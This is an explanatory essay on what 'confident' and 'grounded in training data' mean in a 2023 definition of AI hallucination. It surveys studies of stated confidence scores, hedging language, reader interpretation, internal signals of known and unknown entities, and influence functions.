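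Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak correlations mainly to a lack of variety in the scores. Small pretrained models mostly wrote 8 or 10, and a model that gives every answer an 8 cannot distinguish its probable answers from its improbable ones. Larger pretrained models wrote more varied scores and had higher correlations. In tuned models, the correlation stayed flat or fell with size because the internal probabilities clustered near 1. Newer models did not always do better. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the correlation dropped from 0.34 to 0.22, while the standard deviation of the scores from the 14-billion-parameter pretrained model fell from 1.23 points to 0.71. More widely spread scores went with higher correlations but also with larger distances from the internal probabilities.

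The study also reports that stated and internal confidence are more closely associated on easier tasks. However, the trend across the eight tasks is statistically reliable only if one leaves out Ruin Names, in which the model picks the funny misspelling of an artist's or film's name. The models were often wrong on that task, but their stated and internal confidence agreed comparatively well.

Results for the generation tasks are more favourable to chatbots. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the correlation between stated confidence and (negated) semantic entropy ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 in tuned Llama and Mistral models. The tuned version had a higher correlation than the pretrained version in nine of the ten pairs. On CoQA, which consists of conversational questions about a passage, the tuned models reached 0.25 at most and several were close to zero. Bare factual questions to a chatbot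 are more like those in TriviaQA, so stated confidence may be somewhat informative for them. However, semantic entropy is not on a scale from 0 to 1, so these correlations cannot show whether the confidence scores are too high.

The wording of the prompt matters too. Zhang and colleagues added short remarks to the prompts they gave three models. Some remarks criticised the model's earlier answers, some praised it ("You are a genius") and some were irrelevant, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In another version, they told the models to make their scores reflect their internal probabilities.

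| Addition to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to reflect internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All the remarks, even the insults, raised the stated scores a little and lowered the correlation substantially. The instruction made no significant difference to either. When the prompt included examples with very high scores, the models also gave high scores, and when two examples had identical scores, the models' scores varied less. Because stated scores depend on the remarks and examples in the prompt, they are a poor basis for deciding whether an answer was confident.

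The scores do carry some information about accuracy. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and chose one by majority vote. The chosen answer was right 73.1 percent of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated score raised this to 78.3 percent. But few people ask a chatbot for a score from 0 to 10. They are much more likely to see hedges in its sentences, which this study did not examine.

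### Whether hedges follow internal confidence

Liu and Cohan studied these hedges on 11 datasets, with models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the system prompt, they told the models to express uncertainty by hedging, with at most one marker per sentence. To measure internal confidence, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and had a judge model compare each with the original sentence. If 15 agree with the sentence and 5 contradict it, the internal confidence is 0.75. Like the simpler variant of semantic entropy, this measures repetition.

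A faithfulness score then shows how closely the decisiveness of a response matches this confidence:

F = 1 − (1/L) × Σ | decisiveness(s) − confidence(s) |, summed over the L sentences s of the response

Suppose a response has two sentences. The first is a flat assertion with a decisiveness of 1 and an internal confidence of 0.6. The second contains "probably", and both values are 0.7. The gaps are 0.4 and 0, so the score is 1 minus their average, or 0.8. For a whole dataset, researchers average the scores so that every level of internal confidence counts equally. Otherwise a model that nearly always repeats its answers could score well by stating everything flatly. Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva proposed this measure in 2024, in an early and fairly small study of the mismatch between models' wording and their internal confidence.

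Liu and Cohan give 0.5 as the baseline, the score to expect if decisiveness is unrelated to internal confidence. This is correct for a model that asserts everything, because the gaps between its decisiveness and its confidence are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. But a model that describes every answer as about equally likely to be right or wrong has a constant decisiveness of 0.5. Its gaps lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25, so it scores 0.75, although its wording is just as unrelated to its confidence. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a model's hedges are informative, and uniform hedging can improve the score.

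The mismatch might be harmless if a model used its markers consistently. Users could learn, for example, that its "perhaps" meant what most people mean by "almost certainly". To test this, Liu and Cohan calculated a model's average internal confidence across all the sentences in which it used a given marker, then checked whether that average held elsewhere. On new questions from the same dataset, the average differed from the actual internal confidence by a mean of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the mean error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

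For one of the models, Qwen3-32B, sentences with "likely" had an average internal confidence of 0.63 on PopQA, which contains many questions about obscure people and works, but 0.96 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. "Probably" had almost the same values, 0.66 and 0.96. A user would learn more about the model's internal confidence from the subject of the question than from whether the model wrote "likely" or "probably".

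The models ranked their markers fairly consistently, with a rank correlation between datasets of 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of the consistency thus came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. This gives the tone reading some support, because a definition that divides answers into confident and not confident needs only that difference. But the difference is not dependable, since GPT-5's unhedged sentences on SciQ had an average internal confidence of 0.74, lower than the 0.81 for sentences with "most likely".

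Models also hedged statements that they repeated every time. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, with an internal confidence of 1.00. The instruction to hedge may have caused some of this, so the study cannot show how often chatbots do it unprompted. Its measure of confidence is also hard to interpret for strong hedges. Another sentence with a value of 1.00 says the model is "uncertain" whether the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade. Other answers expressing the same uncertainty would agree with it, so a high value need not mean that the model kept naming Belgrade.

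Prompting has not solved the problem. Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this technique brought models' wording closer to their internal confidence, as people judge it. In all four models, however, the markers' average confidence values moved closer together, which made the markers harder to tell apart.

### The certainty that readers take from the words

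Even if a model hedged consistently, its readers would not all be equally certain. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, the middle half of readers took "we believe" to mean a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. If a confident answer must convey a probability of at least 0.7, an answer with this phrase would meet that threshold for the median reader but fall short of it for at least a quarter of readers.

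*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this variation between readers by representing a statement's confidence as a distribution over the probabilities that readers might take from it. It uses the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, α / (α + β), is the typical reading. The larger the sum α + β, called the concentration, the more readers agree. For example, α = 15 and β = 5 give a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.09. With α = 3 and β = 1, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.19, so readers differ more about what the wording implies.

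Yeh and colleagues also use the word "faithfulness", but they compare the wording with whether the answer is right. They add 1 to α if it is right or to β if it is wrong, and measure how much this changes the distribution:

FD = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and a lower score is better. In the illustration, the concentrated distribution scores 1.44 for a wrong answer and 0.16 for a right one, while the wider distribution scores 1.21 for a wrong answer. A confident error therefore scores worst when readers agree that it sounded confident.

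The researchers used such distributions to choose better hedges. Their method adjusts the typical reading to match how often the model is right, looks up hedges that convey a similar distribution, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. In tests with five open models, it improved calibration by up to 58 percent. However, the distributions in their list of hedges came from language models standing in for readers, and people may interpret the hedges differently.

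*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 301 native English speakers in the United States read questions with a model's explanation of its answer. They estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's internal probabilities. The researchers used 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU for each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for a small version of GPT-4o. In their illustration of the method, the model assigns its answer a probability of 0.46, but a person who has read the explanation estimates 0.95.

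In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference between people's confidence and the model's, and "discrimination gap" for the difference in how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. When the study appeared in a journal, UC Irvine (2025) quoted Mark Steyvers describing a disconnect between "what LLMs know and what people think they know".

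The other 179 participants read explanations of three lengths, each opening with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Both the wording and the length affected their estimates. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate, so an answer can sound more certain even if it keeps all its hedges. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

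The amount of overestimation may differ in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so doubtful answers were common, and the models got only 55, 50 and 63 percent of the questions right. For the multiple-choice questions, the models also had to justify an answer that was already fixed, however improbable it was, which may have made their explanations more persuasive than a spontaneous reply.

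### Tone and probability together

The table compares tone with probability, using a cut-off of 0.5. The Rowling answer comes from Simhi and colleagues' experiments. The carbon dioxide answer comes from Liu and Cohan's experiments, and its value measures agreement among repeated answers. The Tesla answers use the invented probability from the earlier example.

| | High probability | Low probability |
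|---|---|---|
| **Assertive** | J.K. Rowling published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* (0.99) | Tesla's revenue last quarter was $13.6 billion (0.20) |
| **Hedged** | The gas in carbonated drinks is likely carbon dioxide (1.00) | I'm not sure, but Tesla's revenue may have been $13.6 billion (0.20) |

Under the statistical reading of the 2023 definition, the two high-probability answers are confident, however the model words them. Under the tone reading, the two assertive answers are confident. The Rowling answer is confident under both readings, so it is a hallucination under both if nothing in the training data supports it. The flat Tesla figure is a hallucination only under the tone reading, and the hedged one is not a hallucination under either, although the chatbot made up both. The carbon dioxide answer is not a hallucination under either reading, because the training data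 surely supports it, but an unsupported answer with the same wording and probability would be one under the statistical reading.

If confidence means the score a model states, the table cannot be used to predict which answers qualify, because such scores follow internal probability only weakly. If it means the reader's certainty, the assertive answers will usually qualify, but the carbon dioxide answer may too, because the median reader in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey took "likely" to mean 0.70, above the cut-off.

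If a model's tone always matched its probabilities, defining confidence by tone or by probability would pick out the same answers. Such a model would hedge the Tesla figure and state the carbon dioxide answer flatly. It would still wrongly assert that Rowling was the publisher. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect only more knowledge, not better hedging, to reduce them.

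## Whether a model has any confidence of its own

If a language model doesn't assess its own certainty, "confident" can only describe its text, which answers the talk-page question about the word. Emily Bender objects that confidence requires subjective emotion, so on her view no chatbot's answer is literally confident, however probable or emphatic it is. Taken literally, the 2023 definition would then apply to nothing, and anyone who accepts her objection must either drop the word or read it as a description of style.

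According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender argued more broadly in a debate that language models do not understand language, because their training covers only the form of words and not how people use them. A 2026 version of Wikipedia's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* mentions an op-ed in which she and Nanna Inie criticised anthropomorphising AI. The article also cites Kristina Šekrst, who argues that psychological vocabulary obscures the difference between appearing to have mental properties and having them.

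Confidence can be defined functionally, without requiring a feeling. A system is then confident in an answer to the extent that some internal state varies with how likely the answer is to be right and influences whether the system gives it. This definition avoids the point about emotion but does less to answer Bender's point about understanding. A state that merely rises with the familiarity of some words could usefully guide the output without being confidence that anything is true.

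The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater raised a different objection in 2024. They describe the output of language models as "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for its truth. Bullshit is "soft" if the speaker is merely indifferent to truth and "hard" if he also intends to mislead the audience about what he is doing. The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading soft bullshit* reports that they are sure ChatGPT produces the soft kind, since its makers designed it to write like a person rather than to state truths. Whether it also produces the hard kind depends partly on whether it has beliefs, or internal representations meant to represent truth. Their view implies that "confident" in the 2023 definition describes a manner of writing. It also makes grounding in training data less important to the definition, because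 the same indifferent process produces both grounded and ungrounded answers.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature website, objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit does not fit something that is not an agent. This objection has limited force against the soft version of the concept, which requires no intentions, but showing that a model meets this weaker definition also proves less about it. A thermometer has no concern for truth and still registers the temperature. People can also be both indifferent and well informed. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, "without knowing or caring" whether they do. Another politician might know that the compliment is false and give it just as casually. A system could therefore be indifferent to truth and still assess internally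 whether a claim is true. Its indifference does suggest that this assessment would have little influence on what it says, which researchers can test.

### Whether models have credences

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who write about a model's confidence generally mean something mental. They mean credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, which together with an agent's preferences explains what the agent does. Keeling and Street reject two other readings. The first is that "confidence" is shorthand for token probabilities, which they reject because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The second is that it is just a label for useful numbers that engineers can extract from a model. Calibrated numbers would be enough for that purpose, but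 researchers who want honest models ask for more. For example, Stephanie Lin and others warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

This argument is convincing for research on honesty but weaker for engineers who only want to flag doubtful answers. Keeling and Street allow that some scientists may not mean the word "confidence" literally.

Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that models have credences. A model's reports about itself are weak evidence, because training teaches it to reproduce the way people talk. It is more promising to infer credences from abilities. Some models can navigate a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because they have graded beliefs about it. But they may instead be exploiting statistical patterns in language, and more work would be needed to show that credences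 explain the ability better. Keeling and Street also point out that one can treat credences as computational states and still deny that models have any conscious experience.

### Why the usual measurements may miss them

Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may fail. The simplest way is to ask the model how sure it is. A model asked this about Fincher may write "75%", but it draws the number at random from several it could have written, so whether it reports a credence correctly is partly luck. Always picking the most probable token would remove the luck, but it wouldn't show that the number reflects a credence.

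Researchers can instead repeat the question and count the answers. If a model names Fincher in 40 of 100 trials, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, they might infer a confidence of about 40 percent in Fincher. These shares depend on settings that the user controls. One of them is the temperature, T, which enters when the model converts its raw scores for the tokens, called logits, into probabilities:

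p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T)

Here x_k is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose each director's name is a single token and the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. At T = 0.1, the same logits give Fincher a probability of 0.79. Top-p sampling can also change how often the model names Fincher, because it draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the model would name Fincher every time.

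Keeling and Street partly answer their own objection. Models are usually trained at a temperature of 1, and sampling from the full distribution at that temperature adds no distortion. But they still see no positive reason to think that the resulting shares reveal a credence.

A third method uses the model's token probabilities directly, for example by asking "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and looking at the probability of "Yes". But credences are about propositions, not tokens, so the method needs a rule for converting token probabilities into credences. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to "Yes", 0.10 to synonyms such as "sure", 0.10 to "No" and its synonyms, 0.12 to "probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant tokens.

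| Rule | Calculation | Resulting credence |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.60 + 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Affirmations as a share of affirmations and denials | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.875 |

Adding the probabilities of synonyms gives the answer probability for agreement, but this and the answer probability for disagreement do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum corrects that but discards "probably", which is also a valid attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a probability for "Yes" with a probability for "probably". A model may also give different probabilities if the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

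These arguments count against inferring an exact credence from a model's probabilities, but less strongly against making rough comparisons. If a model gives nearly all its probability to "Yes" under every wording of one question, but its probabilities shift with the wording of another, that difference still needs explaining. People's estimates also shift with the wording of a question, and few conclude from this that people have no degrees of belief.

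### Looking for the assessment inside the model

Researchers can also test whether anything in a model distinguishes what it can answer from what it cannot. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and others, studied self-evaluation, in which a model judges whether a claim is true and researchers read the probability of its verdict. This method still depends on output probabilities. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell instead trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a sentence was true. The probe did better than chance.

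The probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but Keeling and Street note that this does not make the information a belief. A probe would also succeed if the model had desires about the propositions and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth. The probe's success also does not show that the model assigns each proposition a degree of confidence. A more basic problem is that researchers train the probe on labelled examples, so it may pick up information that the model never uses.

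To close this gap, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

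They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. In the smaller Gemma model, one of the best-scoring features across all four categories responded to names such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to Wilson Brown, a made-up player, and to "20 Angry Men". The best features were in the middle layers.

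The researchers next put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the model, which declined some of them without intervention. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all, and when they stopped the model from using that feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and the interventions were strong, around twice the size of the activations they altered.

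This is evidence that something like an assessment of knowledge influences what a model says. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that developers train chatbots to decline such questions and that declining is one more way of sounding human. But Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, so chat training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

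The signal affects the model's answers about its own knowledge much less. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the smaller Gemma model favoured "Yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features shifted the answer only slightly. A model can therefore decline a question partly because a name is unfamiliar and still answer "Yes" when asked directly whether it knows the name.

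Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs that a model would be wrong on questions it did answer. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, one feature, measured before the answer began, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature activates on passages about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It may therefore represent unknown information in general, and so also activate on questions the model is likely to get wrong.

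### Familiar names and missing facts

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises it as features for known entities suppressing a default refusal. In a chat, features that represent being unable to answer are active from the start. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses these features because the name is unfamiliar, and Claude declines to answer. The name Michael Jordan activates known-answer features that suppress them, and Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

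The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because Karpathy's name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. The researchers warned that these features explain only part of the behavior, since they had to make large changes to get clear effects. For instance, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

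The Karpathy error shows how this signal differs from a credence. A credence would be about whether Karpathy wrote that paper, but the features respond mainly to his name. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports a similar case in Arabic, where the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai and the steering still works on this mistaken fact. A model can therefore recognize a name even when its information about that name is false.

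The same may be true of the chatbot in Wikipedia's 2023 *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*. The editors supposed that it had no data on Tesla's revenue, but it would almost certainly recognise Tesla. If it worked like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the familiar name could suppress a refusal and leave the model to guess a figure. This is conjecture about an invented example, but it would explain why the chatbot answered without hedging. The model's internal assessment of whether it had an answer would be wrong, and it would not indicate whether $13.6 billion was a better guess than $21 billion.

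### Answering despite signs that no answer is available

A model may also answer when its internal signals correctly indicate that it should abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used three collections of answerable and unanswerable questions, with 1,000 from each. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer, and others depend on a passage that lacks the necessary information.

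The researchers measured each model's preference before it wrote its first token. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that can begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and all the rest, and computed a commit-abstain margin:

Δ = highest logit among the other tokens − highest logit among the abstention tokens

A margin of 0 or more favours answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering 27 percent of the unanswerable ones.

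Nguyen and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of a model produce the margin. Because a model's components add their outputs to a running total, they could give each component an adjustable gate. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then, in one run, they applied pressure to close all the gates and classed the components whose gates stayed open as promoting commitment. In a separate run, they applied pressure to open all the gates and classed the components whose gates stayed closed as promoting abstention. The two groups, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, made up a median of 5.2 percent of a model's components. Components that promote commitment tended to act in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that models build up a preference for answering, which later signals for abstention often do not overturn.

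The interventions only partly support this. Multiplying the output of the abstention components by up to 3 cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 0.296 to 0.197. But it also raised the rate of refusals on answerable questions from 0.320 to 0.415, so it did not simply correct the errors. Surprisingly, removing the commitment components turned far more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components carry much of the distinction between the two kinds of question, and the mean AUROC did fall by 0.17 without them. The components therefore do more than push the model towards answering.

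The circuit nevertheless contains information that the models don't use when deciding whether to answer. A small classifier trained on the contributions of the circuit's components correctly judged whether to answer in 81.4 percent of cases, compared with 69.2 percent for the sign of the margin. Refusals on answerable questions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled questions and may have learned quirks of those collections. These quirks are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the classifier also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two new collections. It did so in all 24 combinations of model and collection, including those with two larger models.

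These results concern questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Their study therefore doesn't cover the claim that J.K. Rowling published her own novel, or the Tesla figure, since that question has an answer that the chatbot lacks. A signal that marks unanswerable questions may not mark answerable ones whose answers the model doesn't know.

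The models tested appear to make some assessment internally, so "confident" could in principle refer to something other than the text. But the internal signals can conflict. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 4B answers an unanswerable question with a margin of +3.25, while the classifier, using the same model's components, indicates that it should abstain. The model was confident if confidence means the preference that determines the output, but not if it means the best available evidence inside the model about whether an answer is warranted. The 2023 definition gives no reason to choose one meaning over the other.

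## What it means for an answer to be grounded in training data

Under the 2023 definition, an answer is a hallucination only if the training data fails to support it. Wikipedia's editors did not explain "justified" or "grounded". "Grounded" could describe at least four relations between a claim and a training corpus, and the choice among them changes which answers count as hallucinations.

### Four senses of "grounded"

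In the narrowest sense, direct statement, an answer is grounded in training data if some document in the corpus makes the same claim, in whatever words. Entailment also includes claims that follow from what one or more documents state. Statistical support requires only that the corpus make the claim probable. In the causal sense, an answer is grounded in the documents that led the model to produce it, whatever those documents are about.

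The table applies all four senses to the claim that Tesla's revenue last quarter was $13.6 billion, using invented corpora. In the third, an analyst has forecast this figure, and her forecasts were exactly right in nine of the ten previous quarters. The last corpus is the one Wikipedia's editors imagined.

| What the corpus contains | Stated | Entailed | Probable | Caused by documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
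| A report that revenue was $13.6 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The revenue of each division, adding up to $13.6 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The analyst's forecast and her record | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing about Tesla's revenue | No | No | No | Yes |

The pattern is this regular only because none of the corpora contains conflicting claims. If one report gave $13.6 billion and a hundred gave $14.2 billion, the corpus would contain the smaller figure but still make it improbable.

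Statistical support has to mean how strongly the training data supports an answer, which is easy to confuse with the probability the model assigns to it. The two may differ if the model is badly trained. If "grounded" and "confident" both meant that the model assigns the answer a high probability, no answer could be both confident and ungrounded, and the 2023 definition would apply to nothing.

A sentence can also be a probable piece of text even though its claim is probably false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were so good. People write such posts all the time, so a good text predictor should rate sentences like it as probable. But almost any such sentence that a model makes up will be false. The corpus supports predicting that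 someone will write a similar post without supporting the claim about Wilkins.

### Influence functions and the causal sense

To find the documents behind an answer, researchers use influence functions, which estimate a counterfactual: how the answer's probability would have changed if the developers had left one document out and trained the model again. Retraining a large model once for every document is out of the question, so the method works from the finished model. It needs two gradients, which are lists of how much a quantity changes when each parameter changes slightly. One gradient, g, is for the logarithm of the answer's probability. The other, g_z, is for the model's loss on the document z, a measure of how badly the model predicts that document. Without z, the logarithm of the answer's probability would change by approximately

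change ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here n is the number of training documents, and H is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the model's current parameters. A clearly negative result means the answer would have been less probable without the document. The formula assumes that leaving out one document changes the parameters only slightly. For large models, researchers can only approximate H.

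The causal sense of "grounded" is too broad to serve as a definition. Every parameter of a trained model depends on the training corpus, so every output is partly caused by that corpus, including the revenue figure a model gives for Tesla when its corpus never mentions Tesla's revenue. If this were enough to make an answer grounded, no output would count as a hallucination under the 2023 definition.

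A more demanding version would require that the influential documents also support the claim. This is close to what "justified" means for people, whose beliefs usually count as justified only if they hold them because of the evidence. The requirement would also count lucky guesses as ungrounded. Suppose a single web page in the training data gives a local politician's birthday, and the model retained nothing from that page but happens to guess the right date. The answer would be ungrounded because it didn't come from the page, even though the page states it.

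### HalluLens's defence of the clause

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for measuring hallucination against training data. Three of its authors co-wrote the survey cited by Wikipedia's editors. Like the survey, *HalluLens* judges intrinsic hallucination against a supplied source, but it redefines extrinsic hallucination as output that is "not consistent with the training data" and that the input neither supports nor refutes. It strictly separates both from factuality, which is whether an output agrees with real-world facts.

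One argument for distinguishing hallucination from factuality is that they are judged against different standards. Factuality has to be judged against an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about who that is, whereas hallucination can be judged using only the material the model had in training or in the prompt. Another argument is that the two problems have different remedies. Having a model decline to answer when it is uncertain reduces hallucination but doesn't add to its knowledge, while giving it access to a search engine does.

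Two examples from Bang and colleagues show the difference between a hallucination and a failure of factuality. In the first, a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo, in 2021. By December 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. Bang and colleagues count the answer as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination, since it agrees with the training data. In the second, a user asks about a bookshop in Hong Kong called Storyhouse, and the model praises its unique collections. This is a hallucination, because no such shop exists and the training data contains nothing about it. A developer would want to know which error a model makes, because newer data would correct the first but probably not the second.

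The examples also show that the definition needs a more exact word than "consistent". A description of an imaginary bookshop need not contradict anything in the corpus, so it can be strictly consistent with the corpus. Bang and colleagues evidently mean that the corpus has to support the answer, and elsewhere they write of "supporting evidence". Their standard is low, however, because support from any part of the training data is enough to keep an answer from counting as a hallucination, even on a controversial matter.

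Whether "Tokyo" is a grounded answer in the Olympics example depends on which sense of "grounded" one applies. A corpus that ends in September 2023 surely contains documents that give Tokyo as the latest host, but it must also contain the schedule for Paris in the summer of 2024. If the prompt gives the date as December 2024, the corpus makes it very probable that the Paris Games have taken place, so "Tokyo" is no longer the answer it best supports. Under direct statement, the model has repeated outdated information, while under statistical support it has given a wrong answer despite adequate information. HalluLens's verdict therefore relies on direct statement, or on a model that lacks the current date.

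### True answers that no document stated

Requiring the training data to state an answer directly is too strict, because it excludes many true answers. Kalai and Vempala mention the inequality 17 < 124398, which perhaps nobody had written down before. In the ordinary sense of the word, a model hallucinates when it invents a book title but not when it produces this inequality. The requirement would treat both as ungrounded, since neither is in the training data.

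Mathematical research provides harder cases. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of 68 of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Five models made one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Astra brought its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets.

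One of the five, dating from 1931, is the oldest problem in the collection. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3} does not, because 1 + 2 = 3. Repeatedly doubling from 1 gives a set of n numbers whose largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and other mathematicians had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

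No document in Astra's training corpus could have stated this result. Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems by August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a results page updated on 29 October, gives June as the latest training cutoff that developers have published for any of the tested models. It is also doubtful that the corpus supported the result statistically, since Erdős had conjectured the opposite and no earlier work had settled the matter. If grounding means entailment, the answer counts as grounded, as it should, because the proof rests on Lean's standard axioms and a large training corpus almost certainly includes the mathematics they express.

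But entailment alone is too loose a standard. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so if Astra had said the conjecture was false without giving a proof, that answer would have been just as well grounded. Its actual answer differed because it included the steps. Entailment therefore works best as a standard if the model has to derive its answer from what the corpus states and someone can check the derivation.

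Solutions can draw on the corpus to different degrees. Adamczewski and Bloom build on a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao about how much earlier literature contaminates a problem, and describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to applying and recombining known results. Their choice of open problems rules out only reproducing a published solution, and they caution that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to an existing method. Astra solved another problem, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts. On a first, superficial look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six solutions, which one would not expect from a model reciting a single text. The model could also consult 476,000 mathematical papers during each attempt, so some of the support may have come from those papers rather than from training.

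### Errors about facts in the corpus

The phrase "not grounded in training data" must also account for false answers to questions whose answers are in the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. He completed it, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT named the right university but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002. DeepSeek and Llama invented other titles and gave the university as Harvard and MIT, respectively.

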